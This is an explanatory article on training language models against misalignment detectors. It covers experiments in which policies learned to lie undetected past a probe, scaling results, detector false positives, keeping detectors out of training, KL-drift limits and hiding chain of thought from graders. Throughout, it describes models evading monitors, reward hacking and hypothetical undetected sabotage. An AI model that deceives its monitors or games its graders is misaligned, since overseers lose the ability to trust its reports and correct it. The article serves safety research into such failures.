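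The 8% figure is uncertain because another language model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were lies, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time. Errors at that rate could account for a good part of an 8% lie rate, but not for the difference between 8% and 93%. The experiment also started with a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, so a different starting model might have given worse results.

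### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave weren't sure whether larger models would do better. A larger model tends to have more distinctive internal signs of lying, which helps the detector, but it also needs fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. They saw no clear trend across three model sizes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment with five Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six smaller Qwen models. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy ended at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from its starting point. Otherwise, a difference between large and small models might only have meant that some had moved further.

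After training with a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies was 34% for the smallest Llama model and still 14% for the largest. The decline with model size was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and unclear below that. The researchers measured every policy with one fixed threshold, separate from the one used in training, so the 14% isn't the share that got past the training detector.

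The improvement came even though larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies at detection rates of 80% or less. But the larger policies already lied less at the start of reinforcement learning, after a first round of training on the labelled answers, and the limit on drift kept them near that starting point. The researchers compared the two influences statistically and found no clear difference in importance in twelve of fourteen sets of experiments. Some of the final honesty was therefore present before the policies could learn much about evasion.

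A variant called SOLiD-Defer is closer to the schemes of Christiano and ARC because it has no expensive labeller to correct the detector. Any answer the detector flags gets a reward of −1, even if it is true. SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the original method when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, with undetected lies in roughly 10–20% of answers. Its results varied more when the detector caught fewer.

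The detector's false positives depended heavily on its training data. When the researchers trained it on answers written by other models and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the strictest settings. A detector trained on a different set of 1,000 examples and applied to the activations of Qwen models flagged over 30% of truthful answers while catching 90% of lies. In one experiment with SOLiD-Defer, the detector flagged up to about half of truthful answers, each of which received −1. Surprisingly, this didn't lead to more undetected lying, but the researchers didn't measure whether training harmed the policies' other abilities.

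### From lies and reward hacks to catastrophes

The most important similarity here between lies, reward hacks and catastrophes is that a policy can gain by continuing them undetected. Lies and reward hacks differ from catastrophes in several other ways, and these differences don't all support the same conclusion.

Every question in these experiments came with a deceptive answer, so the policies had thousands of chances to learn which lies got past the detector. A policy that almost never attempts a catastrophe in training has far fewer chances, so it should be less likely to learn evasion by trial and error. An adversary that provokes more attempts also gives the policy more chances to learn evasion.

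The labels also favoured undetected lies, whereas developers wouldn't knowingly reward a catastrophe. If the harmful bridge in the example scored 0.6, the same as the honest one, training might lead to either evasion or honesty, depending on which required the smaller change. But developers can reward a catastrophe unknowingly, because a dangerous design that looks cheap and elegant may score better than a safe one, much as a reward hack scores better than honest work.

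The policies in these experiments didn't need to understand that they were evading anything, because training reinforced whatever scored well. A deceptive policy that knew how C worked could, on its first attempt, choose a catastrophe that C wouldn't flag. The backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* are a closer comparison in that respect, although people had deliberately trained them to behave badly.

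The greatest difference is the failure rate that developers can accept. Hollinsworth and colleagues reasonably count a fall to 14% as progress, but that is 14 million times the rate of an assistant that fails on one project in 100 million. These experiments can show which conditions encourage evasion, but they can't establish that any condition would make it as rare as it must be when a failure would be catastrophic.

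### Keeping a detector out of training

The simplest remedy is to use the detector only to check the finished policy, not to train against it. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the advantage with a calculation. Suppose 10% of the training methods developers might try produce an aligned AI system, meaning one that does what they intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned system needs only a tiny change to pass.

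If developers penalise failing the test during training, a misaligned system will probably make that tiny change. The chance that a system which passes is aligned then stays near 10%. If they instead train without the test, discard any system that fails it and start again with another method, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%$$

Only 18% of systems pass, so developers would train between five and six on average to get one that did, and discard the rest. For a frontier model, that could be prohibitively expensive.

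The benefit also depends on the quality of the test and the methods. If only 1% of methods work and aligned systems are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a system that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several tests would help if their errors were independent. With the original numbers, a system that passed three such tests would have about a 99% chance of being aligned. But tests that look for similar signs probably fail together. Researchers could check this by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the remaining failures.

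A commenter raised the further problem that the methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. A system that passes on the first try then has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first system fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance, and a system that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. Developers who kept going until a system passed would always end up with one, and it would be aligned 10% of the time, the same as without the test. The post's author replied that some methods would probably fail even if alignment were easy, so testing would still be useful.

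Training and checking overlap, because developers normally use the results of one check to decide what to try next. Information about the detector therefore leaks into later systems, though much more slowly than when every training step uses it. A response to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment. Some signals are more useful in training and others for checking, and the choice affects both how well developers can measure alignment and how much retraining they have to do. Developers who have only one good detector and reserve it for checking lose the improvement it could have made to the policy in training.

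Christiano's suggestion applies the same idea to the inputs an adversary finds. He wanted developers to look for inputs that make a policy misbehave, but thought they might not want to train on them because the policy could overfit. It might learn to behave on those inputs and similar ones while the cause of the failures remained. Developers could instead use each failure only as a warning, prompting them to find the cause and change how they train.

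This keeps the adversary's search informative, because nobody has trained the policy to pass it. It also means that a warning doesn't fix the policy, so the developers have to discard or rebuild it. If they don't understand the cause, they may just try new methods until the warnings stop. Christiano also proposed testing the red team itself, by checking whether its methods catch serious problems in artificial cases. That could reveal problems those methods miss, which an adversary rewarded for C's flags would never report.

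Developers can still train against a detector in experiments, without using the resulting policies. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that researchers who can detect misalignment can study how to prevent or remove it, by repeatedly changing their methods or even training against the detector. It adds that this would be more useful with a more robust detector. With a weak one, researchers might only learn which methods best hide the misalignment.

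### Retraining the detector

Developers who do train against C can update it as the policy changes. Redwood did something similar when it retrained its classifier on each round of successful attacks. If the policy has moved to a kind of harm that C misses, training C on examples of that harm could enable C to detect it.

Someone has to identify those examples first, and C can't because it misses them. Cundy and Gleave could check every lie against a known answer, and Redwood had human readers. For subtle sabotage, developers would need a slower and more competent judge, and would have to keep paying for its work as the policy changed. After each update, training can also teach the policy to exploit the new detector's mistakes. The process might end with a detector that has no mistakes the policy can learn to exploit, or with one whose mistakes are too subtle for the better judge to catch.

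Updating a detector without new information about its misses may achieve little. To check whether their probe had become outdated, Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained it on the activations of the trained policies. The measured rate of undetected lying changed no more than it ordinarily varies between runs. This suggests that their main results didn't depend on reading the original model's activations, but retraining the probe also didn't expose the remaining lies.

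Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used for labelling. This takes fewer resources than obtaining a full set of correct labels. If the two monitors begin to disagree, the policy may have adapted, but a policy that evades one monitor may also evade the other.

### Limiting how far the policy can drift

Another remedy is to make it costly for the policy to move away from a starting point that developers trust. In the bridge example, suppose the starting policy proposes the honest design 90% of the time, a harmful design that C flags with probability 0.9 on 9.9% of occasions, and an unflagged harmful design on the remaining 0.1%. With a penalty of 1, their average rewards r are 0.6, 0.1 and 1. If developers add a KL charge of strength β, the policy with the best total score chooses each design y with probability

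$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting policy. The result depends strongly on β:

| Strength of the charge, β | Honest | Harmful, usually flagged | Harmful, never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 98.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | under 0.1% | 76.8% |

As the penalty for departing from the starting policy weakens, C fires less often. The total share of harmful designs first falls from 6.4% to 1.7%, as training corrects faults that a stronger penalty would preserve, and then rises to almost 77%, as training finds harmful designs that C misses. Developers who could see only C's flags would choose the last row because it has the fewest.

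Strong regularisation requires an honest starting policy, and it limits whatever else the policy might learn. Cundy and Gleave also doubted that it would be practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models were using ever weaker penalties. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider their divergence limit of 0.15 realistic, since the developers of another model reported a divergence of 0.075 in their final run. But they acknowledge that very aggressive training may move a policy further.

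Limiting the divergence is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes. Suppose the starting policy causes a catastrophe once in a trillion outputs, and training raises this to once in a million. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.000013, less than a ten-thousandth of the 0.15 limit. The divergence is an average over all the policy's outputs, so making catastrophes a million times more likely barely changes it. The limit can prevent a policy from lying habitually while still allowing it to become dangerous on rare inputs.

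As a related precaution, Cundy and Gleave recommend algorithms that explore less, such as DPO, along with a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data. They also note that algorithms like GRPO consistently perform better in comparisons, so developers who chose DPO would give up some capability for safety.

### Reasoning that the graders don't see

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. Graders should still penalise models that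 try to exploit their test environments.

The rule separates two uses of a detector. A grader can punish hacks in the model's actions. A separate monitor, which doesn't affect the reward, checks the model's reasoning for signs of hacks the grader missed. If the model learns to evade the grader, its reasoning may still reveal this, because training hasn't directly rewarded it for concealing anything there. The protection may be incomplete, since the same network produces both the reasoning and the actions, so a penalty on one could affect the other.

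The drawback is that developers give up an obvious use of valuable evidence. If a model writes that it intends to sabotage a bridge, they may stop the run or investigate, but they don't penalise the sentence. They have to find a way to change the intention without simply teaching the model to leave the sentence out.

Companies can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI reported that graders had scored chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating, both during training and before deployment, how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For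 example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.
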